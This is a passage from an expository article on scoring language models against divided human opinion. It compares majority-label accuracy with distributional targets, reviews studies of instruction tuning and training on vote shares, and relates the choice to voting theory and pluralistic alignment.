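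*SanSi* (2026) compares this kind of reward with a supervised loss on questions that have correct answers. Over three training runs, accuracy was 71.6%, 71.7% and 71.7% with the reward, and 71.3%, 72.6% and 72.0% with the supervised loss. Expected calibration error was lower with the reward in every run, for example 0.071 against 0.100 in the second. This supports the claim that the reward can train probabilities as well as answers, but the comparison doesn't include a plain 1-or-0 reward. *Narrow Decision Models* only predicts that the plain reward would make a model overconfident. It also notes that when the label is known, scoring the probabilities directly reaches the same optimum without sampling noise. The sampled reward is therefore most useful when a developer can't easily compute the probability of each answer, for example when a model writes out its reasoning first.

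### Agreement with people and agreement with itself

Some training methods reward self-agreement instead of penalizing it. The model answers the same problem many times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the majority of the model's answers. Developers use these methods when they have no correct answers to train on.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such training can collapse and reports collapses in several models learning to solve mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then dropped sharply. Meanwhile, the number of distinct final answers in each batch shrank until a model gave the same answer to entirely different problems.

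A reward based on a human majority also leads to collapse, but onto the majority's answer. With a reward for self-agreement, the result depends on where the model starts. Suppose each answer is rewarded by the share of the model's samples that match it. The expected reward for option k is then q_k, which doesn't depend on p. A model that starts at (0.30, 0.55, 0.15) would collapse onto the second option, although only 30% of people choose it.

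As a remedy, Ye and colleagues propose stopping the updates from changing the answer itself, so that the reward can improve only the reasoning before it. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on nine benchmarks from 41.4% to 43.3%, close to the 43.9% it reached when trained with correct answers. All the samples should ideally reach the same correct answer on a mathematics problem. But the remedy wouldn't restore a spread of answers to an opinion question, because the reward would still favor whichever answer the model's reasoning reaches most often.

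### What instruction tuning does to the spread

The largest comparison of models before and after such training comes from Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*. They combined 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and personality tests, and asked 45 models to predict how groups of people answered. The score is

100 × (1 − distance / distance of a uniform report),

using total variation distance, with the uniform report's distance averaged over each dataset. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform report scores 0 on average. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

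Hu and colleagues compared 13 pairs of models, each made up of a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and its *instruction-tuned* version, which was trained further to follow requests. They grouped the questions by how much people disagreed, measured as entropy divided by its largest possible value. Where people nearly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain fell almost in a straight line as disagreement increased, with a correlation of −0.942, and became a loss at an entropy of about 0.8. On this scale, the running example has an entropy of 0.89 and the education question 0.74.

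The straight line describes averages over groups of questions, and single questions vary much more. In a regression on individual predictions, the model, the dataset and the amount of human disagreement together explain only 17% of the variation in distance.

To find out why tuning has two opposite effects, Hu and colleagues used *mediation analysis*, which splits an effect into a part that works through some intermediate quantity and a part that doesn't. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by 0.11, and each unit of entropy added about 15.6 points, so the drop in entropy lowered the score by 1.74 points, allowing for rounding. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which they attribute to better understanding of the instructions. The net gain was 4.72 points.

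The comparison is seriously confounded because Hu and colleagues read the base models' predictions from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages. They used different methods since tuned models score much worse, often far below zero, when read from token probabilities. Each kind of model gets its better method, but the 6.46 points include any benefit of asking for percentages. If both kinds were read from token probabilities, tuning would look much more harmful.

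Instruction tuning also consists of several stages, only some of which use preferences or rewards. The benchmark includes successive versions of OLMo 2, an open family of models:

| Model size (parameters) | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

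The last three columns are comparable because they all use stated percentages. Scores drop from the second column to the third only for the smallest model, which suggests that preference training isn't mainly harmful. However, these are overall scores, so gains on questions where people agree could hide losses on questions where they disagree.

Hu and colleagues explain the loss on divided questions by the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining penalizes a model for leaving out anything people say, while RLHF lets it concentrate on one highly rewarded answer. The direction matters when a model can't represent its target exactly. It can do so on a question with four options, so minimizing the divergence in either direction leads to the same report. A simpler explanation, from the formula for the KL-penalized optimum, is that the reward has already made the target sharper than public opinion.

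Centaur and Minitaur, versions of Llama 3.1 trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, both did relatively well where people disagreed and worse where they agreed, the reverse of the instruction-tuned versions. Minitaur, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.5, compared with 4.1 for its base model and −0.2 for the instruction-tuned version. Centaur, with 70 billion, scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for its base model, but the instruction-tuned version did better overall, at 16.6.

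### Majority labels or vote shares

Kohli's study offers a cleaner test, because it changes only the labels. Kohli trained the same small language model on 2,179 items from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human judgments per item, and tested it on 467 others. Some versions learned from the majority label and some from the vote shares. A third group learned from *smoothed labels*, which mix the majority label with a uniform distribution. The table shows averages over five training runs, with 30% of the uniform distribution in the smoothed labels:

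| Measure | Majority label | Smoothed label | Vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 0.769 | 0.774 | 0.778 |
| Expected calibration error against the majority label | 0.036 | 0.099 | 0.098 |
| Squared distance from the votes | 0.118 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| KL divergence from the votes | 0.226 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Correlation between model's and people's entropy | 0.487 | 0.460 | 0.643 |

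The difference in accuracy between 0.769 and 0.778 isn't statistically significant, so accuracy alone gives no reason to collect vote shares. The majority label does better on calibration error, but vote shares do better on the other three measures, by a third or more on two of them.

Smoothing makes a model less certain without teaching it which items divide people. When Kohli sorted the test items into three groups by human disagreement, the KL divergence after training on smoothed labels was 0.177 in every group. After training on vote shares, it was 0.121, 0.121 and 0.167. Splitting the squared distance into its parts shows the same pattern. Smoothing removed nearly two-thirds of the calibration error but barely changed the resolution, which was 0.161, compared with 0.160 for the majority label. Training on vote shares raised it to 0.171.

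The models trained on vote shares also did better on squared distance and entropy correlation, so their advantage isn't limited to KL divergence, the loss they were trained to minimize. The advantage remained when Kohli trained on 80 of the annotators and tested against the other 20. Training on three annotators per item gave 81% of the improvement in KL divergence that training on a hundred gave. This fits the theory, since cross-entropy is k-proper.

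### Training a language model on survey percentages

Jo applied the same idea to opinion surveys, using Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The training minimized cross-entropy against the public's percentages on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, with 15% held back for choosing the best version and 15% for testing. These are the average Wasserstein distances from public opinion:

| Version of the model | Distance |
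|---|---|
| Original | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned, on test questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |

Adjusting a single temperature achieved more than half of the improvement. Temperature can't reorder the options, so much of the original error was in how widely the model spread its probability. Fine-tuning could also correct the order, and did so on questions the model had not seen. The last row isn't a practical alternative, because choosing a temperature for each question requires knowing how the public answered it.

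The improvement partly carried over to other topics. When Jo trained on a single topic, such as politics or the COVID-19 pandemic, the distance fell on nearly every other topic, with some of the largest drops on questions about trust in institutions.

Fine-tuning also had side effects. The model trained on OpinionQA became less certain and less accurate on most subjects in MMLU, a test of general knowledge with one correct answer per question. Jo suggests that learning to spread probability over the letters A, B, C and D interfered with choosing a single letter, but didn't test this. A second model, trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud*, improved on MMLU but got worse at writing. It left about one in three short stories unfinished and wrote jokes without punchlines, probably because its training answers were only a few words long.

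## Which idea of alignment each score encodes

Developers can train a model to name the most common answer or match survey percentages, but success at either doesn't show that the model behaves well. Each score implies a view of what a model should do when people disagree. Measuring accuracy against the majority label assumes that the largest group's answer is right. Measuring distance to the population distribution assumes that a model is good if its answers vary in the same proportions as people's. Voting theory has a counterpart to each view, along with decades of arguments for and against it.

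### Accuracy and plurality rule

Modal-answer accuracy treats every question as an election in which each respondent has one vote and the option with the most votes wins. This is *plurality rule*, which for two options is the same as majority rule. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that with two options, majority rule is the only procedure that meets four conditions:

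- It produces a result for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats all voters alike.
- It treats both options alike, so if everyone switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It responds to changes, so if an option is winning or tied and someone switches to it, that option wins outright.

*A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2006) extends the theorem to any number of options. If each person votes for just one, plurality rule is the only procedure that meets the same conditions. The running example, with 55, 30 and 15 votes, shows why. Suppose some procedure picked the second option. Since it treats options alike, it would also have to pick the first option if the first had 30 votes and the second had 55. Now let 25 people switch from the second option to the first. The first option was already winning and has gained votes, so it must still win. But the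 votes are now 55, 30 and 15, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure picks the second option for those votes.

Survey respondents usually choose one option each, so this argument applies to majority labels too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes another argument for majority rule, which is that it gives the largest total benefit if each person gains 1 when a decision matches their vote and 0 otherwise. Dividing that total by the number of people gives respondent agreement, so a model that maximizes agreement disappoints as few people as possible.

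This second argument assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. Suppose 60 people would each gain 1 unit from one option, and 40 people would each gain 2 units from the other. The first option produces a total gain of 60 and the second a total gain of 80. A vote weighted in proportion to each person's stake would choose the second. Survey percentages don't record stakes, so these weights can't be calculated from either the majority label or the full distribution.

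Plurality rule also has practical advantages. A moderation system must either remove a comment or leave it up, and two people who post the same comment can reasonably expect the same treatment. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) accepts that combining people's preferences into one target is useful when a system must choose an action, but objects to treating that target as a representation of what people prefer.

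### Where plurality rule goes wrong

Goodin and List call their defense conditional because it applies only when each person names a single option. They repeat an example by the voting theorist Peter Fishburn, in which 100 people rank three options:

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | X | Y | Z |
| 33 | Y | Z | X |
| 33 | Z | Y | X |

The majority label is X, although 66 of the 100 people rank it last. In two-way votes, Y would beat X by 66 to 34 and beat Z by 67 to 33. The population distribution doesn't show this either, because it contains only first choices, which are 34% for X and 33% each for Y and Z.

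A language model trained on comparisons could end up preferring Y. According to Halpern and colleagues, when developers reduce each comparison to a majority vote before training, the reward model ranks responses by how many comparisons they win, which voting theorists call the *Copeland rule*. Y wins both of its comparisons, so training would favor it, but an evaluator who measured accuracy against the most common answer would mark it wrong. The developer and the evaluator would then be using different voting rules, perhaps without noticing.

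The majority label also depends on how a questionnaire divides the options. If pollsters split the first option of the running example into two nearly identical ones with 28% and 27%, the second option becomes the majority label with 30%. The distribution also changes, but adding the two shares restores it.

A majority label treats a bare majority the same as a nearly unanimous public, even when the label is stable. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of young Malaysians about privileges for the Bumiputera, a category that includes Malays and other indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment across race and religion. Among young Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment. Scoring against the national majority label marks the 49% answer right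 and the 48% answer wrong.

The harm to a minority depends on whether the same people are in the minority on every question. Consider 100 questions, each with a 60 to 40 split. If the minority consists of different people on each question, a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a typical person on about 60 questions. If the same 40% of people are always in the minority, the model agrees with the majority on all 100 questions and with the minority on none. Average respondent agreement is 0.60 in both cases, so the score can't distinguish them. A model that samples from the true split would agree with that minority on about 40 questions and with the majority on about 60. Sometimes giving the minority's answer would therefore lower average agreement by 8 percentage points, to 0.52.

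Amar (1984) raises the same concern about elections and recommends *lottery voting*, in which one randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Discussions of minority rights usually concern demographic groups, but Amar points out that current electoral rules have also denied libertarians and socialists fair representation. Lottery voting is appealing partly because judges have less need to decide which minorities deserve special protection. An evaluator who checks a model's accuracy separately for each age group and ethnicity can likewise overlook people who share an opinion but no demographic trait. The population distribution includes these people even if no one has identified them.

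### People who accept more than one answer

Both scores usually assume that each person has one answer. Chua and colleagues dropped this assumption by asking 20 Malaysians to judge whether chatbot responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses and three judges, who could accept as many responses as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), more than one response had the support of at least two judges, so keeping a single winner would discard other responses that a majority accepted.

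The 79% figure is limited evidence because each prompt had only three judges. They accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If every judgment had been an independent random draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had more than one response with majority support. The figure therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that any particular discarded answer has wide support. The judges' written explanations are better evidence, since some give coherent local or practical reasons for accepting a discarded answer.

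When people can approve of several options, Goodin and List's argument favors *approval voting* instead, given a slightly stronger condition on treating voters alike. Under this rule, the option that the most people accept wins. The target distribution would change too. If 80% of people accept one answer and 70% accept another, the shares add up to more than 100%, so an evaluator would have to score each answer as a separate yes/no question.

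### Distributional pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe several ways a model could reflect people's differing values. One is *distributional pluralism*, in which the model gives each response to a prompt with the same probability as a reference population does. They call such a model well calibrated to the population, but their definition is stricter than calibration over a whole test because it must hold for every prompt.

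"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" also lists accuracy among the possible measures of distributional pluralism. Accuracy is a poor choice because a model maximizes its expected score by always giving the most common answer. The paper's recommendation to compare whole distributions for clearly specified groups, instead of average responses, fits its definition of distributional pluralism much better.

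The case for distributional pluralism is strongest when someone uses a model to represent a public. Sorensen and colleagues mention population simulations, trial runs of surveys, and studies of the internet as a cultural record. A researcher who tests a question on 1,000 simulated people wants about 150 of them to choose the third option if 15% of the public would. A model that follows plurality rule would have perfect accuracy but produce 1,000 identical answers, which wouldn't show the researcher how opinion is divided.

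The same behavior can be harmful when a model gives advice. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a distributionally pluralistic model gives harmful answers as often as the population does. If 1% of people would recommend a dangerous home remedy and a million users ask about it, roughly 10,000 get that recommendation. Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the model to reasonable answers, but then it no longer matches the population. Removing the third option from the running example and rescaling the other two gives (0.65, 0.35, 0). This distribution has a squared distance of 0.035 from the true spread and an infinite expected log loss. A model therefore scores worse when its developer removes a harmful answer, and readers can't tell from the score alone whether the omission was deliberate.

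### Answers drawn by lot

A model that samples its answers from p holds a lottery vote for each user. Voting theorists call this a *random dictatorship*, because a single randomly drawn ballot decides the result. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, uses it to show that political equality doesn't require majority rule. Everyone has the same chance of deciding the outcome, and a view held by 15% of people wins 15% of the time.

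Another advantage of the procedure is that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, a property Gibbard (1977) analyzes in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. In Fishburn's example, plurality rule selects X. If the 33 people who prefer Z all claimed to prefer Y, Y would win with 66 votes and they would avoid X, their last choice. Under a random draw, the same claim would only move 33 percentage points of probability from their first choice to their second. If respondents knew that a model would sample from their survey answers, they would have no reason to misreport them.

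Gibbard's paper proves that if there are at least three options, a procedure must be a mixture of dictatorships if it rules out this kind of manipulation and never selects an option that everyone ranks below another. Gibbard regards this as bad news and doesn't recommend random dictatorship, since such mixtures are "grossly defective" ways for a community to decide.

A random draw can miss a compromise. Suppose half the population wants a large increase in school spending and the other half wants a large cut. Both groups would be 90% satisfied with a small increase and not satisfied at all with the other group's first choice. A random draw gives each group its first choice half the time, for an average satisfaction of 50%. Everyone would rather have the small increase than the draw, but it has no chance of winning because it is nobody's first choice. Plurality rule has the same defect because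 it also considers only first choices.

A language model makes a new draw for each user, unlike an election, where one result binds everyone. Over a million users, sampling from the running example gives about 550,000 people the first option, 300,000 the second and 150,000 the third, so the overall output is proportional and no single respondent decides for the public. But each user still gets the opinion of one randomly chosen respondent. Two users who ask the same question get different answers 58.5% of the time, for reasons unrelated to their situations.

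Sampling can also produce combinations of opinions that nobody holds. Suppose half the population answers "yes" to two related questions and the other half answers "no" to both. A model that samples each answer separately matches both distributions exactly, but half the time its answers are "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. It could avoid this by drawing one respondent at the start of a conversation and giving that person's answers throughout. A score that compares distributions one question at a time gives the same result for both methods.

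### Reporting opinion and choosing an answer

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between the two scores if knowing what people think and deciding what to say are separate tasks. Goodin and List similarly distinguish how a society collects votes from how it turns them into a decision. A model could report the population distribution when asked about public opinion and use another rule when it must give one answer. The evaluator would then use a strictly proper score for the report and check the answer against the rule.

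Starting from the report (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), several rules are possible:

| Rule for answering | Answer |
|---|---|
| Give the most common view | the first option |
| Draw a view at random | any option, in proportion to its share |
| Give one view only if at least two-thirds of people hold it | a statement that people are divided |
| Present every view that at least a fifth of people hold | the first and second options |

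All four rules work from the distribution, but only the first works if the model predicts just the majority label. The moderator described earlier, for example, can't decide from that label alone whether to remove a comment. This is a strong argument for training and testing models on distributions even if they will always give a single answer.

Because the distributions models report contain errors, a model with a better distribution can have lower accuracy. If people split 51 to 49, a model that reports 49 to 51 gets the top answer wrong, but its total variation distance from the true split is only 0.02. A model that reports 98 to 2 gets the top answer right, but its distance is 0.47. The first model's mistake is minor, since its top answer agrees with 49% of people instead of 51%.

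If a report is within a total variation distance d of the population, the share of people who hold the report's top answer is at most 2d below the largest share. For a less common answer to come out on top, the report must understate the most common answer, overstate the less common one, or both, and each error is at most d. A small distance therefore guarantees nearly the best possible respondent agreement. High accuracy does not guarantee a small distance, because a model can have perfect accuracy while putting all its probability on one option, even when the population is divided.

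The argument holds for what a model knows about opinion, but it doesn't settle which answer the model should give. Someone still has to choose among the rules in the table, and even a perfect report of opinion gives no reason to prefer one. If 40% of people believe a false medical claim, a good model would report 40% when asked how many believe it, and say the claim is false when asked whether it is true. Scoring the report tests only the first answer.

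An evaluator also can't make this separation from a log of ordinary conversations, with no way to ask the model for percentages. One model may know that opinion is divided and follow a rule of giving the most common view, while another mistakenly assumes that everyone holds that view. Both give the same answer every time. Asking for percentages would reveal the difference, as it did for the Claude models that stated nearly accurate percentages but gave the same answer almost every time.

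The answers are also what affects users. Sorensen and colleagues cite research in which advice from language models influenced people's later judgments. A model that could describe a minority's view accurately but never mentions it in its answers does little for that minority. An evaluator who cares about this has to examine the answers, even if the reports are excellent.

Training can also blur the two tasks. Scoring ordinary answers by their distance from public opinion trains the model to answer at random, while rewarding agreement encourages preference collapse. Mixing the tasks may also explain why Jo's model lost accuracy on a general knowledge test after training on survey percentages.

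### Objections to both scores

Both scores compare a model with human answers, and a popular answer can be wrong. The classic argument for trusting majorities is *Condorcet's jury theorem*, from the eighteenth century. If each person independently has a better than even chance of being right on a yes/no question, the majority is more likely to be right than any one person, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

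When people are more often wrong than right, the theorem implies that adding more people makes the majority less likely to be right. If each of 101 people is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than those few. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions that have no correct answer independent of what people want, which may include many survey questions, such as how high a priority school spending should have.

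Even when an answer's popularity is evidence that it is true, the majority label discards useful information. Suppose two answers seem equally likely at first and 100 people are each right 60% of the time. Each extra vote on one side multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A 51 to 49 split has a margin of two votes, so the majority is right with a probability of 69%. With a 60 to 40 split, the probability is more than 99.9%. Someone who relies on popularity therefore still needs the vote shares, although the shares aren't themselves probabilities of being right.

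Using either score also requires choosing a population. Suppose 80% of a model's users live in a country where 70% of people say "yes" to a question, and the other 20% live in a country where 20% do. Weighted by users, the majority says "yes", by 60 to 40. If both countries count equally, the majority says "no", by 55 to 45. The weighting therefore changes both the majority label and the distribution. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population should be for a general assistance model such as ChatGPT, but don't answer the question.

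A model can also match the chosen population while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. If a model swaps these figures, its overall distribution is still 50/50, so its total variation distance from the whole population is zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. They therefore argue that anyone who claims a model represents people's preferences has to state whose preferences define success.

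Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that social inequalities shape the opinions that surveys record. A model that copies those opinions can repeat existing biases and exclusions while appearing neutral. Opinions also change, so a model may match views the public no longer holds. Ratto and colleagues propose giving some views more weight than the number of people who hold them would justify, for reasons such as expertise or fairness, and telling users which populations and data contributed to an answer.

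Such weights can change the majority label. Suppose 10% of a city's residents have limited mobility, and 80% of them oppose closing streets to cars, compared with 35% of other residents. Overall, 39.5% of residents oppose the plan. If the two groups count equally, opposition rises to 57.5% and becomes the majority label. A strictly proper score works equally well with either target, because the weighted figures are also a distribution. The score can't show which target is fair, and Ratto and colleagues describe the choice of weights as a matter of policy rather than statistics.

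### Replies that neither score measures

Sorensen and colleagues describe two other kinds of pluralism. *Overton pluralism* means presenting all the reasonable answers to a question, usually in one reply. *Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a perspective on request, such as answering a moral question from a particular philosophical tradition. Neither accuracy nor distance from the whole population's answers measures either ability. Of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani classify by type of pluralism and by whose views they represent, only four address Overton pluralism.

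A model can gain Overton pluralism while losing distributional pluralism. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared versions of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, on 434 contested yes/no questions. They sampled five replies per question from each version and used GPT-4 to classify each reply as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model usually took one side, and its replies to the same question often differed. The version tuned for chat usually presented both sides, and its replies were more alike. Their average similarity was 0.36, compared with 0.17 for the base model, on a scale where 1 means two replies use exactly the same words.

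Lake and colleagues conclude that most of the variety that tuning removed was unhelpful text, and that the longer replies combined information from several of the base model's replies. Their results come from small, old models and rely on another model's classifications. A reply that presents both sides also isn't always better. For example, one of the questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and treating both answers as equally valid would mislead the reader.

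On questions that divide reasonable people, both scores can penalize a balanced reply. Suppose 60% of people answer "yes" and 40% answer "no", and a model always explains both positions. If the evaluator counts "both" as a separate answer, the model gets an accuracy of 0 and a total variation distance of 1, the worst possible result on each. Forcing the model to choose "yes" or "no" could improve both scores, but it would rule out the reply the evaluator wants to assess.
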